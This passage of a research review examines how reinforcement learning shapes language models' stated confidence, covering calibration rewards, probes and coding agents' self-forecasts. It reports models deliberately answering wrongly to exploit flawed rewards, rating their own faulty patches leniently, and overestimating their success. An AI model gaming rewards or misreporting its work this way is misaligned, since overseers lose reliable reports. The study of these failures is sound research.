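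They also tried a game with two levers that were equally good on average. REINFORCE had no tendency to favour either lever, but GRPO came to favour whichever one the agent had been more likely to pull at the start. An agent trained with GRPO therefore acts as if experience had shown its initial preference to be right, but its choices alone don't show that it overrated anything.

Clipping, the limit that both methods place on each update, is the more likely cause of an effect of purely random rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain such an effect, because random rewards have nothing to do with the answers in a group, and PPO doesn't divide by it at all. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit because a 20 percent rise would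 take it above 1. Shao and colleagues suggested that this asymmetry strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too small to act as a useful learning signal. They find instead that clipping makes the model's output less varied, even when rewards are random. They call such output more confident, though the model isn't stating how likely it is to be right. For example, a model might go from giving its most common answer on 60 percent of attempts to giving it on 90 percent, even though random rewards carry no information about whether that answer is correct. Confidence measured by how often repeated answers agree would then rise. Chen and colleagues also find that less varied output doesn't by itself improve accuracy.

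Bereket and Leskovec's forecasts, by contrast, hardly changed with clipping, even when they set the limit at 0.1 percent. Clipping and division are therefore separate sources of bias, and a result about one is little evidence about the other.

Random rewards can also change how capable the model is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained two snapshots of the open model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. One snapshot came from the end of the model's main training and the other from slightly later, after it had started on more specialised material.

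| Snapshot that wrote the answers | Snapshot that learned from them | Accuracy at the start | Average change in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The answers and rewards were the same for both learners, so the difference between them must come from how the models differed before training. Mao and colleagues argue that random updates sometimes strengthen skills a model has but rarely uses. In another test, they replaced the mathematics questions with random text. A later OLMo-2 snapshot's score still rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The score never exceeded 23 percent when the whole prompt was random.

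These changes complicate any test for an inflated self-model. If random rewards raise a model's success rate from 13.5 to 80 percent, a large rise in its confidence could be entirely justified, and an estimate still at 13.5 percent would be too low.

### Forecasts about the world and about oneself

The models in the forecasting experiments estimated probabilities about genes, games and news, not about their own abilities. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to an event whose true probability is 0.7 is wrong about the world, but its estimate of its own forecasting ability may still be accurate.

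A forecast implies how confident the forecaster is in its own guess. If the model trained with GRPO had to answer yes or no on the artificial questions, its forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 would both imply that it was 99 percent sure of its answer, but it would be right 75 percent of the time. Moore and Healy call this overprecision. Nobody asked the model how often it expected to be right overall, so the experiments don't show whether it would have overestimated that too.

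The same training could be used to make a model forecast its own success, and Bereket and Leskovec mention estimating the chance that a prediction is correct as a possible use. The division would then inflate the self-model of an agent that usually succeeds and deflate that of an agent that usually fails. A model that solves 70 percent of some kind of problem would learn to forecast a 0.99 chance of success, while one that solves 30 percent would learn to forecast 0.01.

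A limited search found no study that varies the noise in a language model's rewards and also measures the model's estimate of its own success. Studies that vary the noise have measured the model's performance instead. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write code with different shares of the rewards made wrong. Its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the run without these errors at error rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds false positives and false negatives to the rewards of two small models and measures their accuracy on mathematics problems. It finds that clipping makes training more stable but doesn't correct the bias from these errors.

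Both studies also concern errors in recording outcomes rather than luck in the outcomes themselves. A direct test could train identical models on rewards that involve different amounts of luck and ask each model, before every task, how likely it is to succeed. The question would have to distinguish the model's skill from its chance of being rewarded, because luck would decide some of the rewards. The test would also need a run without luck, since *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO raises a model's confidence even on mathematics problems with fixed answers.

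## What rewards for correct answers do to a model's stated confidence

A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so a reliable checker always gives the same response the same reward. A model trained on such problems still succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, but only because its responses differ. Ordinary RLVR is therefore close to the noise-free control needed to test the effect of outcome noise. If it makes models overconfident, noise isn't necessary for an inflated self-model.

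A model can be uncertain about a question even when the answer is fixed. If it narrows the question down to two options and guesses, it will be right about half the time, and its uncertainty comes from what it doesn't know.

### Confidence before and after training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Some researchers use the probabilities of the tokens in a response as the model's confidence. Others use verbalized confidence, the number the model writes when asked how likely it is to be right. The two can differ, as when a model writes "B" with a token probability of 0.99 and then states a confidence of 80 percent.

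Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured the probability of the token that names the model's choice. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 commonsense questions or 500 content-moderation cases, using either GRPO or supervised tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct label. These are the results on commonsense questions for the smallest and largest models:

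| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, original | 67.5% | 0.299 |
| After supervised tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 |
| After GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 |
| 8 billion parameters, original | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| After supervised tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| After GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 |

The original models were almost certain of nearly every answer, and they stayed that way after GRPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 6.2 points and its ECE fell by 5.5, so its confidence hardly changed. Supervised tuning made the models much less certain, but the reward wasn't the only difference between the two methods. The supervised models learned to give a label directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first.

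In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, token-based confidence did rise during GRPO training on mathematics. Qwen3-8B's average confidence on 2024 AIME problems went from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five sets of problems, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The paper emphasises another measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. That measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Its published formula can't give a value above the ECE, so the researchers probably averaged over the answers in those bins alone. If so, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in those bins grew, while the overall calibration error fell.

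Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence that training after the initial text-prediction stage can worsen calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other question sets. Three other papers report the same comparison for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics: *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

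Expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Accuracy plus ECE is therefore an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence, and the true average is close to this limit if nearly every confidence bin is overconfident.

| Stated confidence, before → after RLVR | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Limit on average confidence (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
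| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93 → 100 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other sets | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93 → 100 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, mathematics | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 90 → 95 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3 → 64.2 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 94 → 96 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, general reasoning | 45.4 → 43.9 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 92 → 95 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
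| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 43.9 → 70.6 | 0.47 → 0.20 | 91 → 91 | 0.64 → 0.78 |

On tasks like those in training, ECE fell every time because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On unfamiliar tasks in the second and fifth rows, accuracy barely changed or fell, and ECE rose. The figures in the second row nearly match those of a model that claims to be certain of every answer but is right 53.9 percent of the time.

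That looks like inflation without outcome noise, but the way the researchers asked for confidence may explain part of it. They told the original model to think about its confidence before stating it, whereas the trained model only had to complete a sentence with a number. When they told the trained model to list possible flaws in its answer first, its ECE on the six unfamiliar sets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the original model's 0.40. Fan and colleagues also asked for a similar analysis, and stated confidence didn't rise in their tests.

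These models were badly overconfident before the training began. Rewarding correct answers left most of it in place and sometimes added a few points.

### Why a reward for correctness leaves confidence too high

An RLVR checker doesn't score stated confidence, so it doesn't correct a model that overstates it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that declining to answer gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never lowers the reward. But neither fact explains why stated confidence would rise, since the same answer gets no more reward at 100 percent confidence than at 60 percent. Any rise must be a side effect of something else the model learns.

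Token probabilities are different, because they are part of the policy and the reward acts on them directly. Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain questions, and A is the right answer to 70 percent of them and B to the rest. If it answers A with probability x, its average reward is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x,

which is highest when x is 1. Supervised tuning instead maximises the logarithmic score,

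0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x is 0.7. A reward for correctness therefore pushes token probabilities toward certainty even though every question has a fixed answer. Always answering A is also the right thing to do here. The probability of 1 becomes an inflated self-model only if someone reads it as the chance that A is correct.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* incorrectly makes the stronger claim that any policy with the highest possible reward must put all its probability on a single response. Putting all the probability on one correct response does earn the full reward, but so does solving a problem by one valid method half the time and by another the rest of the time.

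Reasoning before answering makes token probabilities even less informative. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the original Qwen3 models. The chosen label had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6 to 99.9 percent of responses, depending on the model and dataset. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different label. The model switched to that label at least 92 percent of the time, again with a probability close to 1. The model was copying a conclusion already in the text, and the label's probability measured how clearly the text stated that conclusion.

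Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR can't improve calibration because the model produces no calibrated responses to reinforce. A reward for correctness also wouldn't favor responses that state modest probabilities, even if the model produced some.

Stated confidence has its own obstacle, which is that models use very few numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B and two other open models. Fewer than 5 percent stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at high values. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model tries. If a model states value i with probability π_i, and u_i is the average reward for stating it, the push toward that value is

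π_i(u_i − J),

where J is the average reward over all the values the model states. Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Stating 0.9 earns −0.57 on average and stating 0.3 earns −0.21. If the model states each half the time, the push toward 0.3 is 0.09. If it states 0.9 in 99 percent of cases, the push is 0.0036, about 25 times weaker. The more firmly a model overstates its confidence, the more slowly an honest reward can correct it.

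### Paying for honest confidence

If the missing incentive is the problem, adding one should fix it. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks for an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average reward is

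p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so for any given answer, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.7, for example, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while claiming certainty gives 0.40. Switching to an answer with an even chance of being right gives at most 0.25.

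| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward mattered more than the request for an analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model still had an ECE of 0.34 when it wrote an analysis, while the RLCR model had an ECE of only 0.09 without one. Damani and colleagues also trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the bias from that division can't explain their RLVR model's overconfidence.

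The incentive's effect carries over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where an ECE of 0.21 is still large. When the researchers sampled several responses to such a question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

### Rewards that make failing pay

The Brier penalty works in RLCR partly because it is limited in size. Suppose the reward used the logarithmic score instead, with the same bonus of 1 for a correct answer. An honest model would earn an average of

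p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is −0.19. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 does better, because it earns 0. Answering wrongly on purpose scores higher whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. A bonus of 10 would lower that threshold to about 1 in 8,000, but no finite bonus would eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 0.

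*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Suppose a model always maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. As p increases, an honest model's average reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p). Because f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest at p = 0. For greater accuracy never to reduce the average reward, a correct answer stated with confidence 0 must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence.

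RLCR just passes this test, since a correct answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when stated with zero confidence. If its Brier penalty were doubled, the correct answer would earn −1, and the model would do better to fail on purpose whenever its answer had less than an even chance of being right. The penalty therefore has to be bounded, and the bonus for a correct answer has to be at least as large as the maximum penalty.

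Tan and colleagues checked whether models would find these loopholes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, as in RLCR | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
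| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under the exploitable rewards, some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which was accurate because that answer was certain to be wrong. On modified HotpotQA, the relative losses were larger on hard questions, where the model had less to gain by trying. Models don't always learn to do this, though. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on BigMath, another mathematics dataset, stayed within half a point of that of the model rewarded for correctness alone.

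The same experiments give more evidence that the missing incentive matters. Tan and colleagues designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence either more or less heavily than underconfidence. Models rewarded for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally fell as the penalty for it increased. One model was an exception, which the researchers attribute to its many responses in an invalid format.

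### Whether accuracy and honesty conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that rewards like RLCR's sacrifice accuracy. Suppose a model's confident responses are more often correct than its other responses. An update that makes correct responses more common will then also raise average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two goals pull the update in opposite directions. Formally, their inner product is

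−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ),

where ℓ is the calibration loss, C is average confidence, R is whether a response is correct, and φ is the confidence attached to it. For an overconfident model both factors are positive, so the product is negative.

This calculation treats accuracy as fixed, but the update also raises accuracy. If a model's accuracy goes from 50 to 60 percent and its confidence from 90 to 92, its calibration improves even though its confidence rose. That is roughly what happened on the training tasks in the measurements above. Under RLCR's formula, giving the best answer and reporting confidence honestly maximise the same reward, so any conflict between them concerns only how training reaches that maximum.

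The paper's remedy, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately and applies each reward only to the corresponding tokens. The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated number and a target. The target mixes the correctness of that response with the success rate of all eight responses to the same question. Including the success rate, which is much like the win rates that Singh and colleagues used for football, makes the target less noisy than correctness alone.

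In its tests on five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8 percent accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5 percent and 0.139 for RLCR. The GRPO model was right 57.4 percent of the time when it also had to state a confidence, so RLCR's average accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. The gap was 7.2 points on AIME 2024, but that test has just 30 problems.

Other researchers have found mixed effects on accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' tests, RLCR scored 2.4 points lower than GRPO on mathematics and 2.8 points lower on code, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it scored 1.2 points higher on mathematics. Wang and colleagues also found that DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR. DCPO's ECE was 0.12 on mathematics and 0.32 elsewhere, compared with 0.14 and 0.31 for RLCR. The added penalty may have reduced accuracy in some of these runs, but the loss is neither large nor consistent.

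Tan and colleagues also point out that DCPO's reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a model does best by reporting its true chance of being correct. Suppose a model solves a question 70 percent of the time and can't tell its correct responses from its wrong ones. If the target weights its two components equally, it is about 0.85 for correct responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The model then gets closest to the target on average by reporting 0.85, because that target occurs more often, even though the honest report would be 0.7.

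### Changing how models report confidence

If bunched confidence levels slow learning, spreading them out beforehand should make the same rewards work better. Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times. The researchers then replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. On a question the model solves 60 percent of the time, correct responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level. It learns the reasoning only from correct responses, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

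| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, general reasoning | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other reinforcement learning methods, with no loss of average accuracy. This supports the idea that bunching limits what a calibration reward can achieve. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of bunching, because CalibSFT also gives the model information about how often it succeeds on each training question, which is useful however widely the numbers are spread. The method requires 50 responses per question and an extra round of training. Used alone, it made the model worse at separating right from wrong answers outside mathematics.

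CREDO, a method from Fan and colleagues, measures a model's confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to write a number. It reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the probability of the first relative to the second as the model's confidence, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can then adjust the confidence directly toward a target, whereas a model that writes a number learns only how well that particular number scored. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose results were surprising, such as a confident mistake.

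In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3 percent accuracy, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. In the matching run, GRPO reached 71.7 percent, 0.174 and 0.820. When the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, ECE rose to 0.262, so replacing the written number wasn't enough. However, users can't see the model's confidence in its text, so software has to extract it from the token probabilities.

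### What models encode and what they say

A model may state a poor estimate of its success because it has no better estimate, or because its training never taught it to report the better estimate it has. To distinguish these cases, researchers train probes like those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, which are classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right.

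Such probes often do better than the model's own statements. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.044 for a probe on a forecasting model, versus 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts the model stated at 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains tested. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* finds that a probe on a reasoning model is calibrated, although the model overstates its confidence on factual questions.

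A probe's discrimination, or how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, is better evidence of what a network encodes than its ECE. The probe learns from answers already marked correct or incorrect, so it can reach a low ECE by matching the average success rate without being able to tell which answers are correct. Damani and colleagues' linear probe on their RLVR model had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of only 0.55. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE rose to 0.38.

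By that measure, models trained only for correctness still encode a good deal about whether their answers are right. Fan and colleagues attached a separate predictor to an ordinary GRPO model, and the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.902 on mathematics. They also got more information from the model's stated confidence without retraining it. If the next digit of the confidence could be 7, 8 or 9, for example, they averaged those digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one the model wrote. This raised the GRPO model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 over three runs, while its ECE barely changed.

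*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reaches the opposite conclusion. It infers that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation because a classifier trained on a GRPO model's token statistics had an average AUROC of only 0.575. But the same model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749, so the classifier missed available information.

The gap between what a model encodes about its accuracy and what it states also exists before any reinforcement learning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in the original Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of internal activity that predicts accuracy is at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence. Such a model can change its stated confidence without becoming more or less likely to be right.

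None of these studies ran the same probe before and after RLVR, which would be the direct test. The nearest substitutes gave conflicting results. The AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.796 to 0.749 in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, while the AUROC of Fan and colleagues' averaged digits rose from 0.765 to 0.864. RLVR may slightly reduce a model's self-knowledge in some runs.

The best evidence against serious damage comes from ReDoubt, one of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tested. It takes a model that has finished RLVR and trains only its confidence. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81 and cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.17. On general reasoning, which was not in the training data, ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.24 and AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.70, as high as with RLCR, which had rewarded honest confidence from the start. If RLVR had destroyed the model's information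 about whether its answers were correct, it should have been harder to train the model to express it. Rewards for correct answers seem mainly to affect what a model says about its chances of being right, and much of the overstatement was there before the rewards began.

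## How well finished models predict their own success

Outside researchers can test a commercial model's confidence by asking for its chance of completing a task and comparing the answer with the result. Most recent tests of this kind use agents, which here means language models that work through a task in many steps, reading files, editing code and running commands. The agents usually predict much higher success rates than they achieve. Researchers can't easily use these tests to trace the error to a particular part of a model's training, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with different rewards to see how its confidence changes.

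### Before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software engineering problems. In each task the model had to change an existing program, and automated tests checked whether the change worked. Separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. These copies could read the program's files but not run or edit anything. Before the work began, they saw only the task and the program. Partway through, they also saw what the working copy had done so far, and at the end they saw the finished change (the patch).

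| Average, in percent | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Estimate before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| Estimate three-quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Estimate after seeing the patch | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Estimate after looking for bugs in the patch | 61 | 62 | 47 |

With 100 tasks, chance typically moves a success rate by only 4 or 5 points, so an unlucky sample can't explain gaps this large. Using each model's true success rate as the forecast for every task would have been more accurate than using the model's own estimates. That constant forecast would have had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the models' best estimates from before or after the work scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

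Reading the finished patch didn't help the models tell successes from failures. Before the work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. Afterwards it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. All three scores fell, though none of the drops is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode option to a web browser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45 percent, because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed.

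The models' estimates of success usually fell as the work went on, in 71 percent of GPT's tasks and 97 percent of Claude's. But they fell about as much on tasks the model went on to solve as on tasks it failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the ones it solved. By three-quarters of the way through, Claude's estimates were too low. Its average estimates for the same 100 tasks ranged from 17 to 64 percent, depending on what it had seen. Such a model seems to form each estimate from the information in front of it rather than from one stored estimate of its ability, so no single average represents its self-model.

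Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate lowered average estimates by up to 15 points. GPT's fell by 11 points on tasks it had solved and 12 on tasks it had failed, so the instruction made GPT less confident but hardly better at telling the two apart. A simple statistical correction fitted to the results cut GPT's calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the search for bugs cut it only to 0.30. The search lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. That suggests these two models found some real bugs, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

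### Judging other models' patches

An agent that overestimates its chance of success may overrate itself or overrate patches in general. To distinguish the two, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini estimate the chance that their own and each other's patches were correct on 25 tasks. GPT's estimates averaged 74 percent for its own patches and 51 percent for Gemini's. Gemini's averaged 72 percent for its own and 91 percent for GPT's.

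Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so the error extends beyond their own work. A model that expects most patches to work will overestimate its own success even if it has no special opinion of itself. Gemini overestimated its own patches but rated its competitor's higher, so in Moore and Healy's terms it showed overestimation without overplacement, the belief that one is better than others.

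GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than it rated Gemini's. Part of that difference may be deserved, because GPT solved 13 more of the 100 tasks than Gemini did, but the rest could be favouritism. The comparison covers only finished patches, so it doesn't show whether a model would be as optimistic about another model's chances before the work began.

### Work that appears to be the model's own

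The copies that reviewed patches for Kaddour and colleagues started in new conversations and hadn't written any of the work. Many coding tools instead ask a model to check its work in the same conversation where it did it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes the model a more lenient judge. The paper uses the term to mean rating the same work more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it, which is different from the human bias of the same name.

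In one test of correctness, models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and rated the patches on a ten-point scale. In the neutral version, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated the patch either in the same response where it wrote it or after the patch had appeared as its own earlier reply.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral version, 0.89 in the same response and 0.92 after an earlier reply. The chance that a random wrong patch would outrank a random correct one was therefore about 1 percent in the neutral version, 11 percent in the same response and 8 percent after an earlier reply. The models became worse at telling wrong patches from correct ones because ratings rose most for the wrong ones. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches in the same two formats, the AUROC stayed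 at 0.99, so the format alone didn't cause the drop.

The neutral figure of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that models reviewing patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study did little better than guessing. The wrong patches in the easier test may have been obviously wrong, so the size of the bias could be quite different on harder problems. The ratings also aren't probabilities, so although they rose, we can't tell from them whether the model overestimated its real success rate.

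Khullar and colleagues found a similar effect in multiple-choice tests, where a model rated every option, picked one and then rated them all again. The models tended to raise their rating of the option they had picked, even though their own choice was the only new information they had. People in Palminteri and colleagues' experiment also favoured evidence that supported their choices, but only after seeing results.

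This bias might help explain why two studies disagree about whether models gain or lose confidence during a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked each model to estimate its own chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 watched the work and gave the estimates, and its confidence fell. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so who gave the estimate is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

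Models also tend to prefer their own work to others', and greater capability may not fix this. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more advanced ones judged their own work no more fairly, and sometimes less fairly, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

A model can prefer its own output without having an inflated self-model. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research that traced this preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and their own text is predictable in this way. Such a model would also favour similar text written by others.

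### Decisions when failure costs money

A stated probability matters more if it affects what the agent does. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts, one after another. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could solve about half of them. The model could see all its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted. The researchers ran 512 such sequences.

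If a model accepts a share h of the contracts it can solve and a share f of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

0.5 × h − 0.5 × f.

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, even if it can predict fairly well which tasks are harder. Suppose it instead accepts 65 percent of the contracts it can solve and 35 percent of the rest. It then accepts half of all contracts and earns 15 cents per contract. It earns more because it now uses its predictions to choose contracts, although the predictions themselves are no more accurate.

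By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose, although it was no better than before at identifying which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed either its estimates or its decisions, and its average profit stayed near zero.

Even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50 percent, which doesn't by itself prove poor learning. Suppose a model initially estimates an 80 percent chance of success and gives that estimate as much weight as ten attempts. After four successes and four failures, Bayes' rule would lower its estimate only to 67 percent. For the same results to lower it by less than 2 points, the initial estimate would need the weight of more than a hundred attempts. GPT-4.1's near-constant estimates are therefore hard to justify, unless it had very good reason to trust its initial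 estimate.

The models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates, and consistent with trying to make money while limiting risk. A small drop in confidence could therefore make them decline many more contracts. This suggests that the stated estimates reflect something the models act on, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that gives both an estimate and a decision for each contract may just keep the two consistent.

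### Differences between models and tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two 9-billion-parameter models small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer's terminal, for example to configure a server or repair a program. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. It then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better measure of its real chances than a single attempt would.

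| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite, overestimate in points | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rate | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, overestimate in points | 15 | 24 | 41 |

The models gave lower forecasts for the second, harder set of tasks. Qwen's success rate fell by about 20 points but its overestimate grew by only 3, so its average forecast must have fallen by about 17. The error looks more like a nearly fixed amount added to every forecast than a failure to adjust for difficulty. Moore and Healy's idea that vague estimates lean toward the middle doesn't fit GLM-5.2 on TBLite either. Its success rate was 73 percent, so leaning toward the middle would have produced an underestimate.

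On individual tasks, the forecasts could still be badly wrong. GLM-5.2 and Qwen both forecast an 88 percent chance of success on one task involving a network connection. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, Qwen's forecast of 18 percent was fairly good, as it succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. As in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, seeing a finished attempt seems to have raised the model's confidence when it should have lowered it.

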